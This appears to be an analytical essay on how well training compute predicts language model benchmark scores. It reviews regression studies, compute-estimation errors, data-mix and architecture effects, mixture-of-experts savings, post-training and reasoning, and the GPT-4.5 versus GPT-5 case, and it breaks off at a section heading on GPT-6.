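This ranking would surprise most people who follow AI, and much of it seems to come from how the study counts compute. The figures for Microsoft's Phi models leave out the compute used to generate their synthetic training text. Nvidia made its Minitron models by cutting down a larger trained model and training the remainder to imitate the original, and the study doesn't count the original's compute either. Learning from a larger model can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of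 the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute.

The same problem affects one of the study's most striking results, the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% needed 10²³·¹ FLOP at the start of the data (Google's Flan-UL2) and 10²¹·⁴ by the end (Nvidia's Minitron 4B), a 50-fold reduction. But 10²¹·⁴ FLOP covers only the last stage of making Minitron. Training the larger model it was made from took nearly 300 times as much, which is more than Flan-UL2 used. Anyone who already has a large model can now make a small one with very little compute, but that doesn't mean training from scratch takes 50 times less compute than before. Mertens and colleagues found an 8,000-fold reduction when they included small developers, and the same caution probably applies to that figure.

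The comparison group is also odd, because many of the small developers in it presumably fine-tuned models that Meta or Alibaba had trained. The baseline therefore already reflects part of those companies' skill.

For predicting frontier models, the differences between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI matter most. Their estimated effects lie within 0.26 log-odds of each other, enough to change a 50% prediction by about 6 points. The standard errors for three of them are so large that the direction of these differences is unclear. With the slope held at 0.79, OpenAI's multiplier of 11 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 550. These companies' models used far more compute than most of the sample, so it is hard to tell from the regression whether the slope is steep and the developers are average, or the slope is shallow and the developers are very good.

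The developer terms are also fixed over the whole period, so if a company improved faster than the field, the improvement appears in the residuals of its later models.

### Differences between one developer's models

The residuals are large even among major developers. A model at the 90th percentile turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th percentile, after the adjustments for compute, period and developer. Knowing which company made a model therefore leaves a great deal open. These models include general-purpose flagships alongside models that specialise in one kind of task, and the regression has no term for that. (The design choices that might explain the residuals are the subject of the next section.)

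Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with 785 models on MATH Level 5. The shared efficiency gain was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. The developer also mattered somewhat more for the growth in scores. This makes sense if some developers worked specifically on mathematics, much as the "Claudiness" pattern appeared on tasks that Anthropic had prioritised. Because the results differ between benchmarks, a forecaster can't assume that residuals will be the same size on one benchmark as on another.

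The main results held up when Mertens and colleagues tried quarterly periods, a smooth time trend, two asymmetric versions of the logit, and different lists of major developers, and the shares of variance barely changed. But these checks all use much the same models and the same compute figures, so they do little to guard against errors in the data.

### What the "80 to 90%" refers to

The study's best-known claim is that scale alone explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier (MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions*, 2026, an interview with one of the authors). If this meant that compute explains 80 to 90% of the differences between frontier models, it would contradict the decomposition above, where compute's share of the variance was 32 or 45%.

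The two figures measure different things. For the frontier claim, Mertens and colleagues took the best model in the first period, Llama-2 70B, and the best in the last, GPT-4.5, and calculated how much each term contributed to the level of each model's score, measured in log-odds. Compute contributed 77% for Llama-2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. Compute can contribute this much to the level of a score and still help very little in predicting which of two contemporary models is better. If both used 10²⁶ FLOP, compute contributes the same large amount to each score and nothing to the difference between them.

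Dividing up a level also requires choosing a starting point for compute, because a logarithm has no natural zero. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if compute is counted from about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Counting from 10²¹ FLOP instead would give 62% for Llama-2 70B and 84% for GPT-4.5.

The change between the two models is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on a starting point. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6% and Llama-2 70B scored 30.2%, a difference of 2.5 log-odds:

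| Source of the improvement | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (parts don't add exactly because of rounding) | +2.5 |

On these figures, compute accounts for more than the whole improvement, and GPT-4.5 was rather inefficient for its developer and date. Both conclusions depend heavily on GPT-4.5's compute, which OpenAI hasn't published. The study used an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that tracks AI models.

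That estimate looks too high. Epoch AI put GPT-4.5's training run at 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 100,000 of them running at full speed for 165 days would reach only 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At a more typical 40% utilisation, the range is 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the slope is unchanged, compute would then account for about 68 to 89% of the improvement, and much of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency would disappear.

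Because these estimates were uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without them. DeepSeek-V3 was then the best model at the end of the data, with a score of 73.2%, and compute still contributed most to the improvement, at 1.5 log-odds. But this analysis gives DeepSeek-V3 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, which comes from putting all 671 billion of its parameters into the 6ND formula, although this mixture-of-experts model uses only 37 billion at once. For DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixteenth of the study's figure for V3.

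With Epoch AI's number, compute accounts for about 0.55 of the 1.8 log-odds improvement, or 30%. Better methods would account for the rest. The same counting error would make DeepSeek look less efficient than it was, which may partly explain why it is at the bottom of the developer table.

Compute's contribution to frontier progress in this period could be anywhere from under a third to nearly all of it, depending on the choice of final model and compute estimate. Compute was clearly important, but the evidence that it accounted for 80 to 90% of the progress is weak.

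### Compute, skill and selection

Even with better compute figures, estimates of algorithmic progress could be biased. Whitfill (2025) argued in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments. If the best recipes get the most compute, a regression would attribute some of the recipes' effect to compute and underestimate algorithmic progress. The bias could also run the other way, because a company with better methods may be able to lead the market with a smaller training run and so have less reason to pay for a large one.

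Whitfill simulated this with the dataset sizes and dates from an earlier study of language models, with the true rate of progress set at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when dataset size and the quality of the methods had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The size of the bias depends on assumptions about how much developers differ, as Whitfill says, but it is clearly large enough to matter.

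The earlier study assumed that all developers were equally good at a given date. Mertens and colleagues' developer terms remove lasting differences between companies, which answers part of the objection. They don't correct for a company giving more compute to whichever of its own recipes looks best.

This bias matters less for forecasting than for deciding what to build. As long as companies keep giving their best training recipes the most compute, a large training run is a sign of a good recipe, and the biased slope predicts well. The same slope would mislead a company estimating how much it would gain from using ten times the compute on a recipe it already has.

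Efficiency gains may also depend on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new designs at several scales and found that some innovations improve efficiency more in larger training runs. According to Epoch AI's account of these experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM (an older kind of network) at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying the results to frontier models requires a long extrapolation.

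If newer methods work better at scale, the slope on compute should have become steeper over time. Mertens and colleagues tested this and found slopes of 0.64, 0.77 and 0.80 in the three periods. This increase fits the prediction but is well within the margin of error. They concluded that there was no evidence of a change, though the data are also consistent with a fairly large one.

No outside group seems to have replicated the study so far, although its data and code are public. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an essay from Epoch AI, reaches a similar view of the frontier by a different method. Epoch AI asks whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute could catch up through their own inventions, by copying published methods, or by training on the leaders' outputs. It tentatively concludes that training on the leaders' outputs could narrow the gap several-fold, but that all three together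 probably wouldn't close it. It also says that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, so a company with a lot of compute doesn't always get the score that the trend predicts.

### What this means for predicting one model

The 41-fold gap can be turned into a rough forecast interval. Multiplying its logarithm by the slope gives

log₁₀(41) × 0.79 ≈ 1.27 log-odds

between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Suppose the regression predicts 50% for a new model from a major developer. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, which is an assumption made here for illustration, there is an 80% chance that the score will be within 0.64 log-odds of the prediction, or between 35% and 65%. For a model predicted at 85%, the range would be 75% to 91%.

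By comparison, a threefold difference in compute changes the log-odds by only 0.38, enough to raise 50% to 59%. Two models released in the same season by leading laboratories may well differ in compute by no more than threefold. If so, which one scores higher will depend mostly on factors the regression doesn't include.

Over a wider range of models, compute becomes much more informative, even though neither the slope nor the residuals have changed. The following table shows how much of the variance compute would explain among models of the same period and developer, if both compute (on a log scale) and the residuals were normally distributed and independent of each other:

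| Compute at the 90th percentile relative to the 10th | Share of variance that compute explains |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8% |
| 10-fold | 28% |
| 41-fold | 50% |
| 100-fold | 61% |
| 1,000-fold | 78% |
| 10,000-fold | 86% |

This is why scale can seem to explain nearly all the differences among models released over several years, but hardly any among this month's releases. In Mertens and colleagues' full sample, models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. In Zhu's July 2026 data, for the 58 model configurations with known compute, adjusting for both compute and release date removed no more of the common factor than adjusting for date alone. Zhu attributes this to later models also being larger, so that the two predictors carry much of the same information.

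Model-specific details such as architecture and data mix could narrow the range, but only a little unless they explained much of the residual variance. The range's width in log-odds is proportional to the square root of the variance that remains. If, hypothetically, these details explained a quarter of the residual variance, the range for a model predicted at 50% would shrink only from 35–65% to 37–63%. Explaining half would give 39–61%. Halving the width would require explaining three-quarters, and the range would still be 42–58%.

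Some of the residual variance may be measurement error, which no such details could explain. The regression treats compute as exactly known, so a model with an overestimated compute figure looks inefficient. If the estimates have 90% intervals of a factor of 3 either way, their errors alone would produce about a fifth of the residual variance implied by the 41-fold gap. With a factor of 10, they could produce nearly all of it. Compute estimates for most open-weight models are more accurate than that, but those for many closed models aren't. The scores are also inconsistent, since some came from the developers and not from a common test. For a model scoring near 50%, a 5-point difference between evaluation set-ups is about 0.2 log-odds, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.5 for the residuals.

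In other respects the 35–65% range is too narrow. It is calculated as if the forecaster knew the slope, the developer's effect and the effect of a period that hasn't happened yet. The data also stop in March 2025, and the analysis leaves out ten reasoning models because their inference compute was unknown. Adding them made frontier progress appear less dependent on scale. The 6ND figures also omit most of the computation spent on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-5, was more capable than GPT-4.5 despite a smaller training run, so a forecast from compute alone would have wrongly predicted a decline in capability.

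A forecaster interested only in flagship models may predict more accurately by ignoring the rest. To estimate the compute of models whose developers hadn't disclosed it, Epoch AI fitted curves to the benchmark scores of prominent models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and took the median estimate across several benchmarks. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The major developers' residuals correspond to an average error of a factor of 3.2, again assuming a normal distribution. At a slope of 0.79, an average error of a factor of 2.2 corresponds to a range of about 39–61%, the same range that details explaining half the residual variance would give. However, the test covered only about seven cases, and taking a median over several benchmarks removes noise that a forecast for a single benchmark would still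 have.

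## What architecture and training data add to a prediction

Developers of open-weight models often publish the architecture and a rough breakdown of the training data, so forecasters can check whether these details explain why models of similar scale get different scores. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) did this for 92 open base models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters.

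Liu and colleagues recorded features of each model such as the type of attention and the percentages of web text, code, books, academic papers and reference works in the training data. Because many developers disclose only part of their data mix, they also had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and classified the texts with another language model. They checked this method on models with public training data. The share of web text in the samples correlated closely with its real share (0.92), but the correlation was weaker for code (0.68) and books (0.37).

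### How much the details reduced the error

Their predictor was a set of decision trees. A decision tree sorts models with a series of questions, such as whether they have more than 7 billion parameters, and gives the same prediction to all the models that end up in one group. The predictor started with only the number of parameters and training tokens. Liu and colleagues then added whichever feature reduced the error most, and repeated this until nothing helped. To measure the error, they fitted the predictor to two-thirds of the models and predicted the rest, rotating the thirds. The mean absolute errors, in percentage points, include:

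| Benchmark | Median score as the guess | Log-linear formula, scale only | Trees, scale only | Trees, scale and details | Reduction from details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 15.65 | 11.03 | 6.04 | 5.10 | 16% |
| HumanEval | 11.79 | 8.61 | 8.08 | 6.93 | 14% |
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 16.89 | 9.60 | 9.51 | 6.85 | 28% |
| MMLU, with five worked examples | 12.25 | 8.39 | 3.97 | 3.54 | 11% |
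| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.72 | 3.40 | 2.75 | 2.29 | 17% |
| WinoGrande | 10.14 | 3.99 | 3.39 | 3.09 | 9% |

Adding details of architecture and training data reduced the prediction error on every benchmark, by 3 to 28%. The error fell by 2.7 points on Lambada, but by only 0.3 to 1.2 points on the other benchmarks scored by accuracy. On MMLU, replacing the log-linear formula with a tree-based model given the same inputs reduced the error by 4.4 points, ten times as much as adding the details did.

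Some of that improvement may come from trees identifying model families. All the Llama 2 models were trained on 2 trillion tokens, for example, so the token count is a clue to who made them. Liu and colleagues seem to have split the models at random, so the predictor could learn from Llama-2 13B before predicting Llama-2 70B. If so, the scale-only trees already had some model-specific information, and the table understates how much the details help. But Liu and colleagues also chose the features using the same 92 models on which they measured the errors, which biases the comparison in the other direction.

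If the error distribution keeps its shape, an 11% smaller average error means the details explain about 20% of the variance that scale left unexplained. That share is about 26% for HumanEval and 48% for Lambada. As calculated in the previous section, explaining a quarter of the residual variance would narrow a forecast range of 35–65% only to 37–63%.

### Which details mattered

Training data mattered more than architecture, apart from architectural features, such as a model's width, that also measure scale. The most useful data feature was the share of code, which the predictor used in seven of its 13 benchmark settings. Models trained on a larger share of code did better on HumanEval and worse on language tasks such as Lambada and HellaSwag. A share of 15 to 25% balanced the two, while about 8% looked best for language tasks alone. Models that wrote more web-like text tended to do worse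 on TruthfulQA.

The choices of layer normalisation and positional encoding also improved some predictions, though their effects were small. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers passing through the network to keep training stable, and positional encoding represents the order of the tokens. After a correction for the tendency of noisy estimates to look large, RMSNorm (a simplified form of layer normalisation) was associated with scores 2.3 points higher, and rotary positional encoding with scores 1.5 points higher. Newer models mostly use both, so these figures may still partly reflect other improvements from the same years.

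The list of useful features is less reliable than the predictor as a whole. Liu and colleagues predicted MMLU scores with no worked examples in the prompt and with five. With none, the predictor used the type of normalisation, the activation function and the share of code. With five, it used six completely different features, including the number of attention heads and the share of academic text. The causes of a good MMLU score probably don't change that much with the prompt. More likely, many features are correlated in real models, so one can stand in for another.

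To test whether the data mix causes the differences, Liu and colleagues trained models with 460 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each, changing only the mix. Raising the share of code from 10% to 20% cut the loss on HumanEval from 1.53 to 1.35, but a further increase to 30% cut it only to 1.33. Loss on Lambada rose slightly, from 3.41 to 3.43. These results agree with the trade-off in the 92 models, but the published losses start at 10% code, so they can't confirm the 8% optimum.

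The evidence on web text is weaker. TruthfulQA accuracy fell from 28.9% with 30% web text to 28.0% with 90%, a difference of about seven questions out of 817. Contrary to the prediction, a loss-based measure was best at 50% web text, not at 30%.

These results don't give forecasters a tool for frontier models. Decision trees interpolate, so increasing a model's size beyond the largest they were fitted to doesn't change their predictions. The study also leaves out mixture-of-experts models and post-trained models. Only six of its models have more than 50 billion parameters, and all six are from Meta or Alibaba, so at that size it is almost impossible to separate the effect of a design choice from the effect of the developer.

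### Better data and better recipes

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, avoided the problem of correlated features by training small models on combinations of recipes and datasets. They used one public model recipe and one public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one improved the models as much as using 12 times the compute would, and the same switch in recipes was equivalent to using 3.7 times the compute.

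Improvements from the recipe and from the dataset hardly depended on each other. The sum of a recipe effect and a dataset effect explained 88% of the variance in scores, and some of the remainder was noise. A forecaster could therefore reasonably estimate the two effects separately.

Models released around the same time differ by much less than six years of progress. The gain from data is about 1.5-fold a year. At Mertens and colleagues' slope of 0.79, data a year ahead would therefore raise a score of 50% by only 3 or 4 percentage points.

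How good a dataset is also depends on the benchmark. The Pile, which includes academic papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse in this experiment than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in English, and much of the Pile's specialised text probably didn't help with those. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a programming test.

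### When training data imitates capability

Developers know which benchmarks will be used to test their models, and many prepare for them. They may add question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining data, or choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark scores in small experiments. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They distinguish it from leaking the test questions themselves and don't consider it cheating. But it can make one model look more capable than another when the only difference is that the first was trained more on that kind of test.

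They compared 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after, when developers had begun to report such practices. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K.

The researchers couldn't undo the newer models' earlier practice, so they gave every model the same large amount of additional practice. For MMLU, they fine-tuned each model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics exercises. Afterwards, the newer models led by 0.5 points on both benchmarks, which was not statistically significant. The older models had gained much more from the fine-tuning than the newer ones.

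Two more experiments support this explanation. When the researchers gave the extra training only to older models, those models outscored the versions without it by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When they trained both groups further, the difference disappeared.

The other experiment changed the format of the questions. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the usual method checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it the options. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Changing MMLU to the continuation format eliminated the newer models' significant lead. The newer models had evidently become better at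 answering multiple-choice questions but not much more knowledgeable for their compute.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because hundreds of thousands of mathematics exercises can teach a model both mathematics and the style of the test. The newer models may really have been better at mathematics, even if the older ones could catch up with little extra training.

The extra training also reduced some differences between developers. Before it, Qwen1.5 looked better than Llama 2 at equal compute, and the Pythia models scored no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed similar curves. Qwen1.5's developers had included instruction data in pretraining, which may partly explain why it looked efficient in Ruan and colleagues' conversion to Llama-2-equivalent compute.

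Equal preparation through fine-tuning also made compute a much better predictor. Among the older models, a log-linear fit to compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before fine-tuning and 95% after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples. The models' wide range of compute can't explain this improvement, because that range was the same before and after.

Whether a forecaster should correct for test preparation depends on what they want to predict. For a published MMLU score, it is useful information about the model, since the preparation will raise the score. For an unfamiliar benchmark, or for usefulness after a customer has fine-tuned the model, a lead that came from preparation is likely to shrink. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar results on five other benchmarks and for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. All these models predate the large reinforcement-learning runs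 of recent years, however. (Post-training recipes are the subject of the next section.)

### Why a benefit can depend on scale

Researchers usually test a new architecture in small models first. Suppose it matches the old one's loss with half the compute. The saving will stay twofold in a large model only if loss falls at the same rate in both architectures as compute grows.

Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove is a × C^(−b) for each design. If the new design needs f times less compute to match the old one, then

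a_old × C^(−b_old) = a_new × (C/f)^(−b_new)

Solving for f gives

f = k × C^(1 − b_old/b_new)

where k doesn't depend on compute. With equal exponents, f is the same at every scale. With invented exponents of 0.08 for the old design and 0.10 for the new one, f grows 1.58-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. A fivefold saving at 10¹⁶ FLOP would then become a 79-fold saving at 10²² FLOP. But if the old exponent were really 0.075, it would become 158-fold, so a small error in measuring the exponent can double the forecast.

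The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, mentioned in the previous section, is a real example. By contrast, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that changes to the transformer since 2017 gave about the same small benefit at every scale tested. These changes included the normalisation and positional encoding that Liu and colleagues studied. Most of the changes individually saved less than half the compute.

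Multiplying the gains from separately published improvements would also give too high a forecast. The individual gains multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but all of them combined gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

The LSTM comparison can't help rank today's leading models if they are all transformers. It mainly suggests that the next big change in architecture could look unimpressive in small experiments.

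### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models are a current example. They replace some of a transformer's layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. This lets the total number of parameters grow with little extra computation per token.

In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models to test which parts of the mixture-of-experts design matter. Mixture-of-experts models never beat ordinary dense ones at 10 or 20 million active parameters, but even badly configured ones often did at 50 million and above. Someone who had tested only the smallest sizes would have rejected the design. The small models' weak results apparently came from their training budget and not from size alone, because with 5 to 20 times as much data their results were close to those of the 50-million-parameter models.

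The number and size of the experts had the largest effects. At a fixed amount of computation per token, loss kept falling as Li and colleagues added experts, even when the total expert parameters were 128 times the active ones. Mixing experts of different sizes made no difference, and adding an expert that processes every token either made no difference or made results worse. Most reasonable ways of balancing work between experts performed about equally well.

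In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to over 300 models to predict how much compute a mixture-of-experts model saves over a dense one. They found that the saving grows with training compute and with the share of experts left inactive. The formula predicted that a model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, would need less than a seventh of the compute of an equally capable dense model. They trained this model and a dense one with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens, and the mixture-of-experts model did slightly better.

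Putting either parameter count into 6ND will therefore give the wrong forecast. Suppose the dense model scores 50% on some benchmark and the trend has Mertens and colleagues' slope. The mixture-of-experts model should score about the same, but the forecast would be 34% using its active parameters and 59% using its total parameters.

Much larger models show a similar saving. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, including a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 4.7 billion active ones, both trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model matched the dense one or came within a few points of it on every benchmark, with about a seventh of the active parameters. It also used a new form of attention, so the mixture-of-experts design may not account for the whole saving.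 Still, the architectural effect is much larger than any in Liu and colleagues' study of dense models, and a forecaster has to know both the total and active parameter counts to allow for it.

The best data mix may also depend on scale. The developers of K2-Horizon predicted each mix's benchmark scores at full scale rather than simply picking the mix that scored best in small experiments, and this led them to use a lot of web text. Patel and Han suspect that strict filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare. A large model needs far more text, and if filtering removes most of the available text, training has to repeat what is left dozens of times.

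## Post-training, reasoning and inference compute

A developer can turn one pretrained model into several quite different products. These products share the same architecture, data mix and pretraining compute, so those details can't explain why one scores higher than another.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train two models from Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba. They trained one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Both got better at mathematics. But on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, with 1,024 attempts at each problem, one model could solve more problems than the base model and the other could solve fewer. Knowing the training recipe isn't enough to predict the result either, because the same mathematics training changed the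 performance of Qwen and Google's Gemma 3 12B in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

Adding post-training compute to the 6ND figure wouldn't solve the problem. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, which was only 3.75% of its pretraining compute. At Mertens and colleagues' slope of 0.79, 3.75% more compute would raise a score of 50% by about 0.3 points. The actual effect of reasoning training is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that it lets a model reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. At the same slope, a tenfold increase in compute would raise a score of 50% by 19 points. Epoch AI based its estimate on limited data, and the effect varies between benchmarks, but even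 a much smaller effect would exceed 0.3 points.

### What pretraining compute makes attainable

Pretraining compute may still limit how good a model can become, even if it doesn't determine the score. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this limit from thousands of post-trained models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. For each amount of pretraining compute, they looked for the 98th-percentile score, which only 2% of models exceed. They used a sigmoid:

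boundary = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + β log₁₀ C)))

Here y₀ is the lowest value of the boundary, L is how far it can rise, and a and β set where and how steeply it rises. C is the pretraining compute of the base model, so all models made from the same base have the same C. Zhang and colleagues required β to be zero or more, so the boundary never falls as compute grows.

The quantile regression here applies a penalty of 0.98 for every point by which a model's score exceeds the curve, and 0.02 for every point by which it falls short. The penalty for a score above the curve is thus 49 times the penalty for a score equally far below it, so the total penalty is smallest when about 98% of the models are below the curve. An ordinary fit would run through the middle of the scores, because it treats models above and below the curve alike.

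Fitting a curve to the best scores would have been simpler, but the best score tends to rise with the number of models people try, and one odd model can determine it. For example, Benchmaxx, a model made from Llama 3.2 1B, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best models from the same base scored 36% and 8%. The name suggests that its maker tuned it for the benchmarks, though Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate.

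To test whether the boundary lasts, they divided the models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted the curve to each period and checked it against the next. The estimated boundaries at 10²⁴ FLOP, fitted to all the periods together, and the results of these tests were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | 98th-percentile score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Change between periods |
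|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | academic knowledge | 56% | stable |
| GPQA | difficult science questions | 42% | stable |
| BIG-Bench Hard | varied reasoning tasks | 70% | stable |
| MuSR | multi-step reasoning about stories | 54% | stable |
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 83% | some increase early on |
| MATH Level 5 | competition mathematics | 54% | rising |

"Stable" means that the share of new models below the old curve was within 2 points of the intended 98%. This is a loose criterion. A useless boundary fixed at a score of 100% would meet it, because every model would be below the boundary and the error would be exactly 2 points. A curve with 96% of new models below it would also count as stable, although twice as many models as intended would exceed it.

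The penalty used for fitting is more informative because it also depends on how far each model is from the curve. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the penalty on models from the next period was 21% lower for the sigmoid than for a single boundary that ignored compute. Compute therefore helps only moderately to predict what is attainable. The tests covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so they don't show how well the curve extrapolates to larger models.

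Zhang and colleagues fitted another formula for the attainable score, based on model size and date, and added over 2,000 newly tested models released up to March 2026. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Small models caught up in mathematics, but larger ones kept their advantage on MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge.

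These estimates show how quickly a boundary can become outdated. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens uses about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the leaderboard data up to March 2025 put the mathematics boundary at 54% for that much compute. A forecaster who applied this boundary to small models a year later could have underestimated their scores by 40 points. The comparison is rough, since newer small models may have been trained on more tokens, but compute alone probably doesn't explain a difference this large.

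### Attainable scores and actual scores

Zhang and colleagues also found that more compute often went with a lower score among base models, but much less often for the post-trained boundary. They concluded that compute predicts a model's potential more reliably than it predicts the model's score before post-training.

Part of this improvement comes from using a boundary, which summarises many models and so smooths out much of the variation caused by the peculiarities of each base model's training. Some of the difference would probably remain even if post-training did not make compute a better predictor of scores.

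The boundary also doesn't predict any particular model's score, since by design 98% of models fall below it, some of them far below. How useful it is as a prediction depends on the benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, base models already score close to the boundary, so post-training has little room to change the result. On MATH Level 5 and IFEval, they score far below it, and a forecaster who knows only the compute can't tell how much of the gap a developer will close. A leading laboratory probably closes more of it than most contributors to a public leaderboard, so the boundary should be a better guide to its flagship models than the average score.

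Zhang and colleagues found that among frontier models, including closed ones, scores rose clearly with compute on GPQA Diamond but showed no pattern on MATH Level 5 or a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition. Unreliable compute estimates for closed models can't fully explain this difference, because they would also have weakened the trend on GPQA Diamond. In mathematics, differences in post-training seem to have mattered more than differences in compute.

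### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's 2025 releases are the clearest case of pretraining compute misleading forecasters. GPT-5, released in August, was more capable than GPT-4.5, released in February, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 was very likely trained with less compute.

The amounts are uncertain because OpenAI published neither. Epoch AI has more evidence about GPT-4.5's chips and training time than about its total FLOP. Its ranges for chips and training time imply roughly 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation, as calculated earlier. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, a forum discussion, estimates 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming 100,000 H100 chips running for three months. Epoch AI's comparison with GPT-5 gives no FLOP figure for GPT-5, so it indicates which model used more compute but not how much more.

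Epoch AI uses an example to explain why OpenAI would train with less compute. Until reasoning models appeared in late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. For a model like GPT-4.5, that might mean $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. With the new reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance after only $20 million of pretraining. These figures are illustrative and cover only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

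OpenAI could in principle have combined the new techniques with a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the post-training data. Post-training a larger model takes more experimentation, and OpenAI was under pressure because Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a shortage of chips as another reason. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would probably have occupied around half of them for three months, when OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments.

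Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, so a forecaster extrapolating that trend would have expected GPT-5 to use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a large overestimate. A forecaster who knew the correct compute figure would have falsely predicted a decline, as mentioned earlier. For example, if GPT-5 had used a tenth of GPT-4.5's compute, the slope of 0.79 would have put it at 71% on MMLU-Pro, compared with GPT-4.5's 84.6%.

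GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern in which leading models used less training compute than the trend implied. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year, which compounds to 56-fold over the two and a half years after GPT-4. But Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models from those years, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Llama 4 Behemoth used more, but wasn't clearly better than other companies' best models.

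The comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is also unequal because GPT-4.5 wasn't a reasoning model. GPT-5 benefited from both the new training and the additional inference compute that reasoning uses. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, GPT-4.5 may have been well below the boundary for its compute. The extra pretraining may therefore still have been useful despite GPT-4.5's disappointing scores, but those scores show that a forecaster couldn't rely on it without knowing what OpenAI would do next.

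### Did GPT-6 use more compute?

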